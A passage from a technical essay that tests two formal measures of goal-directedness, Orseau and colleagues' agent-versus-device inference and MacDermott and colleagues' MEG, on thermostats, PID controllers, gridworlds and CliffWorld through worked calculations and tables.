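The measures so far score a controller by what happens to the temperature. Orseau and colleagues instead infer whether a goal or a direct rule better predicts the controller's actions. The observer has to list the possible goals and rules, and for simple controllers the answer depends mostly on those lists.

### The method

The calculation has four steps.

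1. List the rules that might link the system's observations to its actions, and give each rule d a weight w_d. The weights add up to 1. The probability of the recorded actions under a "device" description is then M_d = Σ w_d P(actions | observations, d).
2. List the goals the system might have, with weights w_u, and work out the best action for each goal in every situation. Assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The probability of the recorded actions under an "agent" description is M_g = Σ w_u P(actions | observations, u).
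3. Before looking at the record, treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely.
4. Apply Bayes' rule, which gives P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, so the method averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the system took the better one on m of T steps. The average is

∫ (1 − ε)^m ε^(T−m) dε = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)],

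where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps out of T. A system that never errs has m = T and gets 1/(T + 1). If there are more than two actions, each error also costs a factor for guessing which of the wrong actions the system took.

For devices, Orseau and colleagues sort the observations into contexts, and give each context its own unknown probabilities for the actions. A context that occurs n times, with action i taken n_i times, contributes

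(A − 1)! × n_1! × n_2! × … × n_A! / (n + A − 1)!,

where A is the number of actions. M_d is the product of these contributions. With two actions, each contribution is the same as the agent formula above, so a device description pays for an unknown error rate once per context, while an agent description pays only once.

### The gridworld tests

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The device rules set the triangle's direction based on its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which gives 24 contexts. The agent descriptions used more information, including the triangle's position and a map of the grid.

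Running in circles and following walls were classified as device behaviour. Going straight to the magenta balloon and taking a clumsy route to the blue balloon, in 66 steps instead of 36, were both classified as agent behaviour. The table gives the surprise of three of the records in nats, where a lower number means a better description. The last column is for guessing among the four directions, which gives a surprise of ln 4 = 1.39 nats a step.

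| Behaviour | Steps | Device | Agent | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 25 | 18.0 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| Clumsy route to the blue balloon | 66 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 91.5 |
| Random movement | 100 | 141.6 | 144.1 | 138.6 |

On the clumsy route, the evidence favors the agent description by 11.5 nats, or odds of about 100,000 to 1. The triangle made many mistakes, but reaching the balloon was difficult enough that the goal still predicted the triangle's moves better than any simple reaction did.

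Random movement has a 0.92 probability of being a device, but this only means that the device description does less badly than the agent description, since both do worse than guessing. The probability also depends on the list of goals. If we add a fifth goal, indifference, under which all four directions are equally good and equally likely, the agent description improves to 140.2 nats and the result changes to agent, with a probability of about 0.8.

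Another test shows the same dependence. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. The surprise of this record was 92.1 nats if the triangle was assumed to be an agent with one fixed goal, and 64.5 nats if it was assumed to be a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the surprise for an agent fell to 30.3 nats. Allowing for a change of goal switched the inference from clearly a device to clearly an agent. A thermostat with a lower setpoint at night would need a similar allowance.

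### Testing the knife edge

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between agent and device because describing it as one is about as simple as describing it as the other. They give no numbers for the thermostat, but one can calculate them from their formulas.

In this example, a thermostat always heats a cold room and cools a warm one, and the room is cold on half of the steps. The three candidate goals are holding the setpoint, always heating and always cooling, each with a weight of 1/3. After ten steps, the calculation is as follows.

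- "Hold the setpoint" predicts all ten actions, so it gets 1/11.
- "Always heat" and "always cool" each predict five of the ten. As C(10, 5) = 252, each gets 1/(11 × 252).
- The agent description gets M_g = 1/3 × 1/11 × (1 + 2/252) = 0.0305.
- The device description has two contexts, cold and warm, with five faultless steps in each, so M_d = 1/6 × 1/6 = 0.0278.
- The probability of an agent is 0.0305/(0.0305 + 0.0278) = 0.52.

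That is close to even, but the odds in favour of an agent grow roughly as T/12. After 100 steps, M_g is 1/303 and M_d is 1/51², so the probability of an agent is 0.90. After 1,000 steps, it is 0.99.

"Hold the setpoint" and "heat when cold, cool when warm" predict the same action every time, so the thermostat's actions in those extra steps can't favour one over the other. The difference comes from the error rates. The device description has a separate error rate for cold and warm rooms. It gives heating a probability of 1/2 the first time the room is cold, 2/3 the second time, 3/4 the third time and so on, and the product of these after n visits is 1/(n + 1). When the room is warm for the first time, the device description starts again at 1/2, however reliably the thermostat has behaved in the cold. The agent description has a single error rate, so reliability in a cold room counts as evidence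 of reliability in a warm one.

We can remove this advantage by giving each device rule a single error rate too. With two contexts and two actions, there are four possible rules, each with a weight of 1/4. The thermostat's own rule fits the record perfectly with no errors, and the opposite rule fits it perfectly with an error at every step. Half of the device weight therefore fits the record, compared with a third of the agent weight, so the probability of an agent is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40 and stays there however long we watch.

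Even this figure depends on which error rates and goals we allow. Most people wouldn't say that a system follows a rule it always breaks. If we allow only error rates below one half, the opposite rule no longer fits, and the probability of an agent settles at 0.57. If we instead keep all the error rates and add a fourth goal, getting away from the setpoint, each goal matches one rule exactly, and the probability is 0.50 for any record. So the knife-edge remark is right when the two lists match in this way, and then we can't learn anything about the thermostat from the method.

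### Why the device class decides the verdict

Real thermometers report more than "cold" or "warm". Suppose we sort the readings into ten bands, five below the setpoint and five above, and the thermostat visits each band ten times without error. The goals are the same three as before, so M_g is still 1/303. If every band has its own error rate, M_d is (1/11)^10, and the log odds for an agent are

10 ln 11 − ln 303 = 24.0 − 5.7 = 18.3 nats,

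or about 86 million to 1. The table applies five different device classes to this one record.

| Device class | Log odds for an agent (nats) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten bands, a separate error rate for each | 18.3 | almost 1 |
| Ten bands, any of the 1,024 rules, one error rate | 5.1 | 0.994 |
| Cold or warm, a separate error rate for each | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Ten bands, rules that switch at one temperature, one error rate | 1.2 | 0.77 |
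| Cold or warm, any of the four rules, one error rate | −0.4 | 0.40 |

The more a device description leaves open, the worse it scores. The description in the first row has ten separate error rates, and each adds a penalty of ln 11 = 2.4 nats. The second row allows 1,024 rules, and narrowing these to one rule (or its opposite) adds a single penalty of 6.2 nats. The fourth row allows only the 20 rules that change action at most once along the temperature scale, such as "heat below this point and cool above it". Most engineers would probably choose this class, because they know that thermostats work this way.

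In the fourth row, an agent is still slightly more likely than a device, partly because the observer assumed the right setpoint for the agent. If the setpoint could be any of the nine boundaries between the bands, there are 11 possible goals, including "always heat" and "always cool", and only one fits. The probability of an agent then falls to 0.48, which is close to even again.

A finer thermometer has the opposite effect. With 100 bands visited once each and a separate error rate for each band, the log odds for an agent rise to 63.6 nats, even though the thermostat and the room have not changed.

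*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* replaces the device mixture with policies drawn at random, and its appendix compares its method with this one. Its method scores a policy by how much more often it results from optimising a random reward function than from choosing a policy at random. With our three goals in place of the random rewards, optimising produces the thermostat's policy one time in three. A random choice produces it one time in four with two contexts, and one time in 1,024 with ten. The score is therefore 1.3 or 341, depending on how finely we divide the temperature scale.

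These results are consistent with the conclusion of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

### PID controllers

A PID controller is easy to describe as a device because its rule needs only three numbers, one weight for each term. If each weight can take 100 values, there are a million possible rules, and specifying one of them takes ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats.

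We apply this to the test room's P controller, which is a PID controller with two of its weights set to zero. The method needs a finite number of actions, so we give the heater 41 settings, from −2 to +2 in increments of 0.1. Over 100 steps without an error, the device description takes 13.8 nats for the weights and ln 101 = 4.6 nats for the unknown error rate, or 18.4 nats in total.

The goal of holding the setpoint predicts this controller's actions very badly. The best action for that goal is −0.9x, which the planner chooses, while the P controller chooses −0.4x. After rounding, they pick the same setting only about 7% of the time. Under the agent description, 93 of the 100 actions are therefore errors, and the total log loss is 372 nats, slightly worse than the 371 nats from guessing at random among the 41 settings. By this calculation, the evidence overwhelmingly favors calling the P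 controller a device, even though it removes most of the variation in temperature.

The error model assumes that mistakes are random, but the P controller always corrects less than the planner would. A goal that penalises large heating or cooling actions as well as temperature errors explains this. If the controller's goal is to minimise the long-run average of x² + 2.27u², its best rule is exactly u = −0.4x.

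To check this, suppose the future cost of an error x is 1.82x², apart from a constant due to the disturbances. The best action u minimises 2.27u² + 1.82(0.9x + u)², which gives u = −0.4x. This action reduces the error to 0.5x before the next disturbance, so the cost per squared degree is 1 + 2.27 × 0.4² + 1.82 × 0.5² = 1.82, as assumed.

If the weight on heating can also take 100 values, this agent description costs 4.6 nats for the weight and 4.6 for the error rate, or 9.2 in total. That beats the PID description by 9.2 nats, because the PID description had to specify two weights that turned out to be zero. Against a device class that contains only P controllers, which needs just one number, the two descriptions tie. (These totals ignore small effects from rounding the heater's settings.)

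PI is harder to describe as an agent. The test room's disturbances are independent, so for any goal that adds up the costs of temperature and heating at each step, the best action depends only on the present temperature. The running total has no use. It does become useful to an agent that believes pushes persist. The planner in the previous section that expected each push to repeat used the rule u(t) = −0.9x(t) − d(t−1). Working out d(t−1) from the room equation and substituting it turns this into

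u(t) − u(t−1) = −1.9x(t) + 0.9x(t−1),

which is a PI controller with a weight of 0.9 on the present error and 1 on the running total. Describing a PI controller as an agent can therefore require a belief about the room as well as a goal, and the observer has to choose both.

### A planner that heats before a cold spell

An agent description is more useful when a controller acts on a forecast. Suppose the test room is at its setpoint, the heater is limited to one unit, and a forecast correctly predicts two pushes of −1.5. A controller that waits for the cold can't fully offset the pushes, and the room falls to 0.5 degrees below the setpoint and then 0.95 below. A planner that minimises the total squared error heats the room to 0.49 degrees above the setpoint one step before the first push, so the room falls to only 0.06 degrees below the setpoint and then 0.55 below. The planner's total squared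 error is 0.55, compared with 1.15 for the controller that waits.

To an observer who records only the temperature, the planner seems to have made a mistake by heating a room that was already warm enough, and both descriptions would count this as an error. The observer therefore has to record the forecast too, which makes the list of contexts much longer. If the forecast is either "cold" or "mild" for each of the next six steps, there are 64 possible forecasts. Combining each with a room above or below its setpoint gives 128 contexts.

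Suppose each of the 128 contexts occurs once, the heater has two settings, and the planner always makes the best choice for holding the setpoint. A device description with a separate error rate for each context can predict the choices no better than chance, so encoding them takes 128 ln 2 = 88.7 nats. The agent description takes ln(3 × 129) = 6.0 nats, which is 83 nats fewer.

Most of that lead could disappear if a short rule gave the same actions, such as "heat if the room is cold or will be at the next step". If this were one of 1,000 candidate rules with a single error rate, the device description would take only 11.8 nats. But a rule like that works only in easy cases. The planner for the Zurich house chose 72 heating powers at a time, accounting for sunshine and a changing setpoint. A rule that reproduced its choices without planning would probably need a very long table, while the goal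 would still fit in a sentence. AlphaGo's policy network was a similar case.

### Planning free of charge

The comparison still slightly favors the agent description. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing how the environment works and calculating the best action for each goal. In the gridworld tests, Orseau and colleagues did this in advance for all four balloons. The comparison penalizes the agent description for choosing a goal and for an unknown error rate, but not for the map or the planning. A device description that did the same planning would have to include the map and the planning method in its rule.

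One way to account for this is to give shorter descriptions more weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest Solomonoff's prior, which gives a computer program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A simple rule such as "heat below the setpoint" then gets a large weight no matter how finely the thermometer divides the scale, which removes most of the thermostat's 18.3 nats.

This prior also limits the odds in favor of an agent description. Some device program contains a planner and a model of the environment, and can act on any goal it is given. If this program takes c bits, every agent description has a matching device description that is only c bits longer, so the odds for an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the record is. With c = 50, for example, the log odds can be at most about 35 nats.

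The inference is also limited in the other direction. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how to turn any deterministic policy into a goal of nearly the same length. The goal gives a reward of 1 for doing what the policy would do and 0 for anything else, and the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. For a thermostat, the goal would be to heat when the room is cold and cool when it is warm. Attributing this goal to the thermostat adds nothing to the rule it already follows, much like attributing to the lectern a desire to stay where it is.

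Armstrong and Mindermann studied how to infer what people want from their behaviour, and showed that simplicity alone isn't enough to identify the right answer. A policy that pursues a goal competently is about as simple to describe as one that has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it. The thermostat's opposite rule, which fitted the record by failing at every step, was a small example.

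If the lists of agent and device descriptions both include every computable description, the shortest description on one list can be at most a fixed number of bits shorter than the shortest on the other. That number depends on how much code it takes to write a planner, or to express a rule as a goal, in the chosen programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that switching languages can change the length of a description by an arbitrarily large constant. This may not matter much for a complicated planner, but it could easily decide whether a thermostat counts as an agent or a device, because the thermostat's two descriptions differ by a few bits at most.

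### Charging for running time

A speed prior also takes into account how long a program runs. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a version in which a program's weight is 2^(−ℓ)/t, where ℓ is its length in bits and t is its running time. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. A device program that planned 12 on-or-off heating steps by trying every sequence would check 4,096 sequences, which would lower its weight about as much as adding 12 bits. A table of reactions would run quickly but take many more bits to write down.

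Orseau and colleagues favour a speed prior for devices because it penalises the all-purpose planning program for its running time, so an agent description can get further ahead of a device description. But they warn that almost everything may look like an agent if planning time is penalised for devices and not for agents. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on a goal's length, which changes its prior weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). An agent description with a 20-bit goal would then start another 20 bits, or about 14 nats, behind.

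This compensation seems arbitrary. It penalises a long goal even if acting on it takes no planning, and barely penalises a short goal that takes a lot. Penalising both sides for the computation they use would be more consistent, but it still wouldn't exclude goals that merely restate a rule. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that detects such a goal and runs the original rule directly, which takes hardly any extra time.

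The priors are also hard to use. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. Filan and colleagues show that theirs is computable, but in general the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the record. The gridworld tests instead used equal weights for the goals and a table of contexts for the devices, so they didn't test either prior.

### Can behaviour settle the question?

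A later result raises doubts about the whole approach. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some combination of goal and environment. McGregor was also an author of the 2018 paper. The theorem covers the bang-bang thermostat, given a finite set of readings, and also a heater that is permanently off. A heater switched by coin toss is different, because no goal makes tossing the coin strictly better than every other policy. (It can be the best policy if the comparison leaves out some alternatives, such as those that need a memory.)

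McGregor and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), sets out how to interpret a system as having states that combine beliefs and desires. Their approach treats such interpretations as optional and usually allows many for the same system.

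The theorem guarantees that a suitable goal exists, but that goal may be long or unnatural. The planner still has the advantage that one simple goal predicted its actions under 128 combinations of forecast and temperature. But the theorem does mean that a controller can be called an agent only relative to a restricted or weighted list of goals. MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues define by comparison with random action, doesn't need a list of devices but still needs a list of goals.

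Changing the thermostat's surroundings gives more information than watching it for longer. *Discovering Agents* considers a heater altered so that it cools the room. Suppose we make this change after the 100 faultless steps and use the original device class, with two contexts and two error rates. The room is cold and the thermostat signals for heat, as before. An agent that wanted to hold the setpoint and knew about the alteration would send the opposite signal, so this step is an error under the agent description. The probability that the thermostat is an agent drops from 0.90 to 0.08. After ten such steps, it is below one in a trillion.

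The size of this drop depends on assuming that the agent would know about the alteration. An agent unaware of it might keep signalling for heat until it noticed the room getting colder, so a fair test would give it time to learn. An ordinary thermostat would never change its signal, so the device description would keep predicting it correctly.

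## Computing maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) compares a goal with random guessing rather than with a list of device rules. MacDermott and colleagues start from a goal, written as a utility function U that scores how good each outcome is, and proceed as follows.

1. For every average utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
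2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system does.
3. Subtract the score of guessing uniformly among the available actions.

The first step allows for a system that pursues its goal badly. Choosing the most random policy at each level of success means assuming nothing about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

When there is a single decision, all the policies in the first step have the same form. In situation s, the probability of action a is

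π_β(a | s) = exp(β U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β U(a′, s)),

where U(a, s) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all the actions a′. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. A negative β favours the worst action. Choosing a level of success is therefore the same as choosing β, and the score of a policy π is

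MEG = max over β of E_π[ Σ (ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/A)) ].

Here A is the number of actions, the sum runs over the decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does. The result is in nats.

### A thermostat with two settings

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. In the heating version, the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, and the thermostat can heat or cool. The utility is +1 for heating a cold room or cooling a warm one, and −1 otherwise.

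Suppose the thermostat chooses the correct action 80% of the time. The model policy chooses it with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The model policy's average log score is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between the two actions with equal probability scores ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the thermostat's MEG is 0.19 nats.

| Thermostat | Right direction | Best β | MEG (nats) |
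|---|---|---|---|
| Always corrects | 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Usually corrects | 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always heats | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Wired backwards | 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

The thermostat that always heats is perfectly predictable, but it still scores zero because knowing the goal doesn't help anyone predict it.

The last row looks wrong at first. A thermostat wired backwards heats warm rooms and cools cold ones, and it gets the same score as one that works. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and always being wrong is as unlikely as always being right. For anyone who would rather call such a system negatively goal-directed, they suggest multiplying the score by the sign of

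E_π[U] − E_random[U],

which makes the backwards thermostat's score −0.69. They leave the correction out of their own definition for simplicity. In a later measure, by Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, performance worse than random counts as negative from the start. For heating controllers the signed version seems clearly better, since nobody would want a backwards thermostat to tie for first place.

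Multiplying the utility by any nonzero number, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged because β adjusts to compensate. For example, MEG is the same whether the utility is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log score of the model's predictions for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its behavior hadn't changed.

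### A timid controller

Now suppose the room is 2 degrees too cold and the heater has three levels, which warm it by 0, 1 or 2 degrees. If utility is minus the square of the remaining error, the levels have utilities of −4, −1 and 0. One possible controller always picks the middle level.

No value of β predicts this well. At β = 0 the middle level has a probability of 1/3, and a large β puts nearly all the probability on the highest level. The best compromise is β = 0.27, which gives the three levels probabilities of 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48. The timid controller's score is then

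ln 0.363 − ln(1/3) = −1.013 + 1.099 = 0.085 nats,

out of a possible 1.10.

The timid controller's score depends on which goals the observer allows, and it can be much higher if the goal isn't fixed in advance. For a class of possible goals, MEG is the highest score that any goal in the class achieves. If the goal can be any function of the resulting temperature, one candidate is "keep the room 1 degree below the setpoint". The middle level is the unique best action for that goal, so the timid controller scores the full 1.10 nats.

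With so much freedom, the measure may stop distinguishing controllers. Suppose the room with the two-setting thermostat starts 1 degree too cold or too warm, and heating or cooling moves it by 1 degree. The room can end up at the setpoint or 2 degrees above or below it. For each of the four deterministic rules, including "always heat", some ranking of these three temperatures makes that rule uniquely best, so all four score 0.69.

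### The score depends only on average success

When the goal is known, the timid controller's low score has a simple explanation. MacDermott and colleagues show that as β changes, the predictive score changes at the rate

E_π[U] − E_β[U],

the system's average utility minus the model policy's. All scores start from zero at β = 0, and the only thing about the system that enters this formula is its average utility. In a given environment, any two controllers with the same average utility therefore have the same known-goal MEG.

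For example, an erratic controller might pick the highest level 75% of the time and turn the heater off the other 25%. Its average utility is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −1, the same as the timid controller's, so it also scores 0.085 nats, even though the timid controller never varies. Known-goal MEG therefore resembles a rescaled measure of performance. It ranks controllers that do better than random by average utility, though the gaps between their scores differ from the gaps in utility.

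### Problems with several steps

A controller normally makes many decisions, and each one affects the situations that follow. To find the model policies for such problems, MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. It resembles ordinary planning, except that the value of a future situation isn't the value of the best action available there. It is

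(1/β) ln Σ exp(β × value of each action),

which allows for an agent that will go on making mistakes.

Suppose a room is 2 degrees too cold, and at each of two steps the heater can add 1 degree or stay off. Only the final squared error counts, and β = 1.

- After heating once, the second step offers 0 for heating and −1 for staying off. The situation is worth ln(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.31, and the model heats with probability 0.73.
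- If the heater stayed off at the first step, the second step offers −1 and −4, and the situation is worth −0.95.
- At the first step, the choice is therefore between 0.31 and −0.95, and the model heats with probability 0.78.

The model assigns a probability of 0.78 × 0.73 = 0.57 to the actions of a controller that heats both times. The log of this probability is −0.56, compared with −1.39 for two 50/50 guesses, so the controller's score at this β is 0.82 nats.

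The full algorithm starts with some β, computes the model policy in this way, and compares its average utility with the controller's. It raises β if the controller does better and lowers β if the controller does worse. The predictive score has a single peak as a function of β, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. This controller heats perfectly, so β keeps rising and the score approaches 1.39 without reaching it.

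If the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function at the same time, typically by changing the weights of a neural network that represents it. This search can stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

### Heaters with more settings

The highest possible score is ln A nats per decision, where A is the number of heater levels. It rises from 0.69 for two levels to 1.10 for three and 2.40 for eleven. More levels don't raise the timid controller's score if the heater still covers the range from 0 to 2 degrees, in smaller steps, and the controller still always picks 1 degree.

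| Levels | Timid controller (nats) | Highest possible score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.085 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 1.61 |
| 11 | 0.051 | 2.40 |

The timid controller's score falls with more levels because random guessing gets better. Choosing at random gives an average utility of −1.67 with three levels and −1.40 with eleven, which is closer to the timid controller's −1. Dividing by the highest possible score doesn't remove the effect, since the timid controller's score still drops from 8% of the maximum to 2%.

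The test room shows a similar effect on a larger scale. Suppose every controller has a heater that runs from −10 to +10 in steps of 0.1, which makes 201 settings, and the goal is a small squared error. The model policy is then a bell curve centred on the planner's choice, −0.9x. For a controller with long-run variance V, the mean squared difference from that choice is V − 1, because the new disturbance contributes the remaining 1. For the P controller, V − 1 is 0.33. A bell curve with that variance has an average log loss of 0.87, plus ln 10 = 2.30 because the settings are 0.1 apart, for a total of 3.17. The score is ln 201 − 3.17 = 5.30 − 3.17 = 2.13 nats per step.

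| Controller | Long-run variance | MEG (nats per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.26 | 0.86 |
| Bang-bang, using only −1 and +1 | about 1.44 | about 1.99 |
| PI | 1.38 | 2.07 |
| P | 1.33 | 2.13 |
| Planner | 1.00 | 5.30 |

The P controller does much better here than in agent-or-device inference, where the goal of holding the setpoint predicted its actions slightly worse than guessing did. That method counted every departure from the planner's choice as equally bad. MEG's model assigns higher probability to small departures than to large ones, and the P controller's departures are mostly small.

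"Off" scores 0.86 although it ignores the temperature. The baseline is a heater that picks a setting between −10 and +10 at random, and leaving the room alone works far better. The sign correction doesn't help, because "off" beats the baseline.

The heater's specification matters at least as much as the controller does:

- Halving the steps to 0.05 raises the planner's score to 5.99 nats and leaves the others where they were. Only a controller that hits the best setting exactly gains from the extra precision.
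- Halving the range to −5 to +5 takes about 0.69 nats off the scores of the planner, P, PI and bang-bang controllers, although they hardly ever use the settings that have gone.
- If the bang-bang controller's heater has only the two settings it uses, its score drops from 1.99 to 0.69. This is the highest score possible with two settings, since cooling a warm room and heating a cold one is then the best anyone can do.

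A MEG score for a controller therefore means little without the list of available actions.

### Dead bands and other missing inputs

A thermostat with a dead band is deterministic, but it can look partly random to an observer who records only the temperature, because its action also depends on its current setting. The rule for a cooling appliance in *Multilevel Monte Carlo Method for Statistical Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Soudjani, Majumdar and Nagapetyan, 2017) includes this setting as an input.

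The air conditioner described earlier runs for 20 minutes and rests for 27, so it is on 43% of the time. At any temperature inside the band, the best prediction from temperature alone is roughly a 43% chance that it is on. This prediction has an entropy of 0.68 nats, so no goal could improve on a 50/50 guess by more than about 0.01 nats per step, even though the device is fully deterministic.

Adding the present setting to the inputs makes the device predictable, but the goal has to change too. If the goal is only to keep the temperature close to 20 °C, the best action is to cool whenever the room is warmer than that. The air conditioner chooses the best action only about half the time, because it keeps cooling down to 19.25 °C and then waits until 20.75 °C, so its MEG for that goal is close to zero. A goal that also penalises switching on and off would predict the device's behaviour much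 better, and is closer to what the manufacturer wanted.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system that takes instructions can be properly assessed only if the goal refers to the instruction. For a thermostat, the instruction is the dial setting. Suppose the occupants set the dial to 18 °C half the time and 21 °C the other half, and the thermostat always chooses whichever of two heater settings matches. A goal that refers only to the temperature must favour the same heater setting every time, so the score is zero. If the goal can also refer to the dial, the score is 0.69.

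### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and the goal is at the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. The agent receives +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent an extra square upward.

In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but moved at random with probability ε. The unknown-goal scores come from a search over utility functions represented by a small neural network.

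| Chance of a random move (ε) | Known goal (nats) | Unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policy becomes random, as they should. The known-goal score is already very low at ε = 0.1. It depends only on average reward, so the random moves must have reduced the reward a lot, which is plausible next to a cliff. The small rise at the end may mean that the policy had become slightly worse than random, which an unsigned score can't distinguish from slightly better.

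The second experiment used policies with no random moves, but made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Known goal (nats) | Unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that known-goal MEG decreased as the task became easier. The score fell overall but rose from 16.8 to 18.9 in the last step, a rise they don't explain.

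Achieving a goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness when more choices satisfy the goal. Suppose a heater has eleven levels, the occupants are equally happy with k of them, and the controller always picks the same acceptable one. Under the assumption that the controller pursues the goal, each of the k levels is equally likely, so the score is ln(11/k). It falls from 2.40 nats for one acceptable level to 1.01 for four.

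The unknown-goal score barely changes because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewards only those squares fits its behaviour better. The search also has limits. In the first row, the unknown-goal score averaged 34.3, but it would have been at least 37.8 if the neural network could represent the true goal and the search had found the best fit.

These scores are much larger than the thermostat's because they are totals for a whole run. Each move is a choice among four directions and can contribute at most 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 nats requires at least 28 moves.

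### Temperature and comfort

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect the final target only through an intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate variable as toward the final target. For example, people heat a room to be comfortable, but if a thermostat can affect their comfort only through temperature, it is at least as goal-directed toward temperature as toward comfort.

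Suppose the heater affects comfort only through temperature. The proof converts any goal about comfort into a goal about temperature by assigning each temperature the average value of the comfort it produces. Every policy has the same average utility under both goals. Any model policy available under a comfort goal is therefore also available under a temperature goal, so the best prediction assuming a temperature goal is at least as good as the best assuming a comfort goal.

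The timid controller shows how large the gap can be. Suppose its three levels leave the occupant comfortable with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the goal can be any function of whether the occupant is comfortable, the best-fitting goal is comfort, with β = 0.64, and the score is 0.02 nats. If the goal can be any function of temperature, the score is 1.10 nats.

An observer therefore doesn't need to follow the effects of heating very far to find evidence of a goal. But a high score for temperature doesn't show that temperature is the system's ultimate goal. The theorem also doesn't apply if the heater affects comfort other than through temperature, for example through a noisy fan.

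### What MEG leaves out

MacDermott and colleagues note that the calculation requires trying other policies in the environment or in a model of it. A log of temperatures and heater settings therefore isn't enough. They also note that the calculation may be too slow for large problems, since their experiments went no further than CliffWorld.

The score depends heavily on which variables the goal can refer to. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest score, because the goal can simply restate the policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer leave actions out of the goal. That works only if the remaining variables don't reveal the actions, and in the timid controller's room the final temperature reveals exactly which level it chose. A system may also score low because nobody measured what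 it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that the system has no goals.

MEG also depends on which situations the system encounters. Suppose a thermostat always heats a cold room but decides by coin toss whether to heat a warm one. It scores 0.69 if the room is always too cold and zero if the room is always too warm. With equal numbers of cold and warm steps it scores 0.13, well below the average of those two scores, because a single β has to fit both cases. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system after changing its environment might separate real goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to future work.

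Behaviour alone may also mislead. A thermostat whose sensor reads 2 degrees too high looks incompetent, though it responds perfectly to what it senses. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, address this problem by also examining a system's internal states. They had a language model navigate grid mazes and trained classifiers to read its activations. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. In another test, they left a useless key in the maze, and 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went toward it. Known-goal MEG would capture only how much the non-optimal moves reduced utility, not that most of them went toward the key.

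### Objections

Rajcic and Søgaard make more basic objections in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. The first group concerns goals that the system can't affect. They argue that the definition would count any system as directed toward any such goal. For example, if there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. A stone that can't move raises the same worry. The equivalent in a heating system is a thermostat with cut wires.

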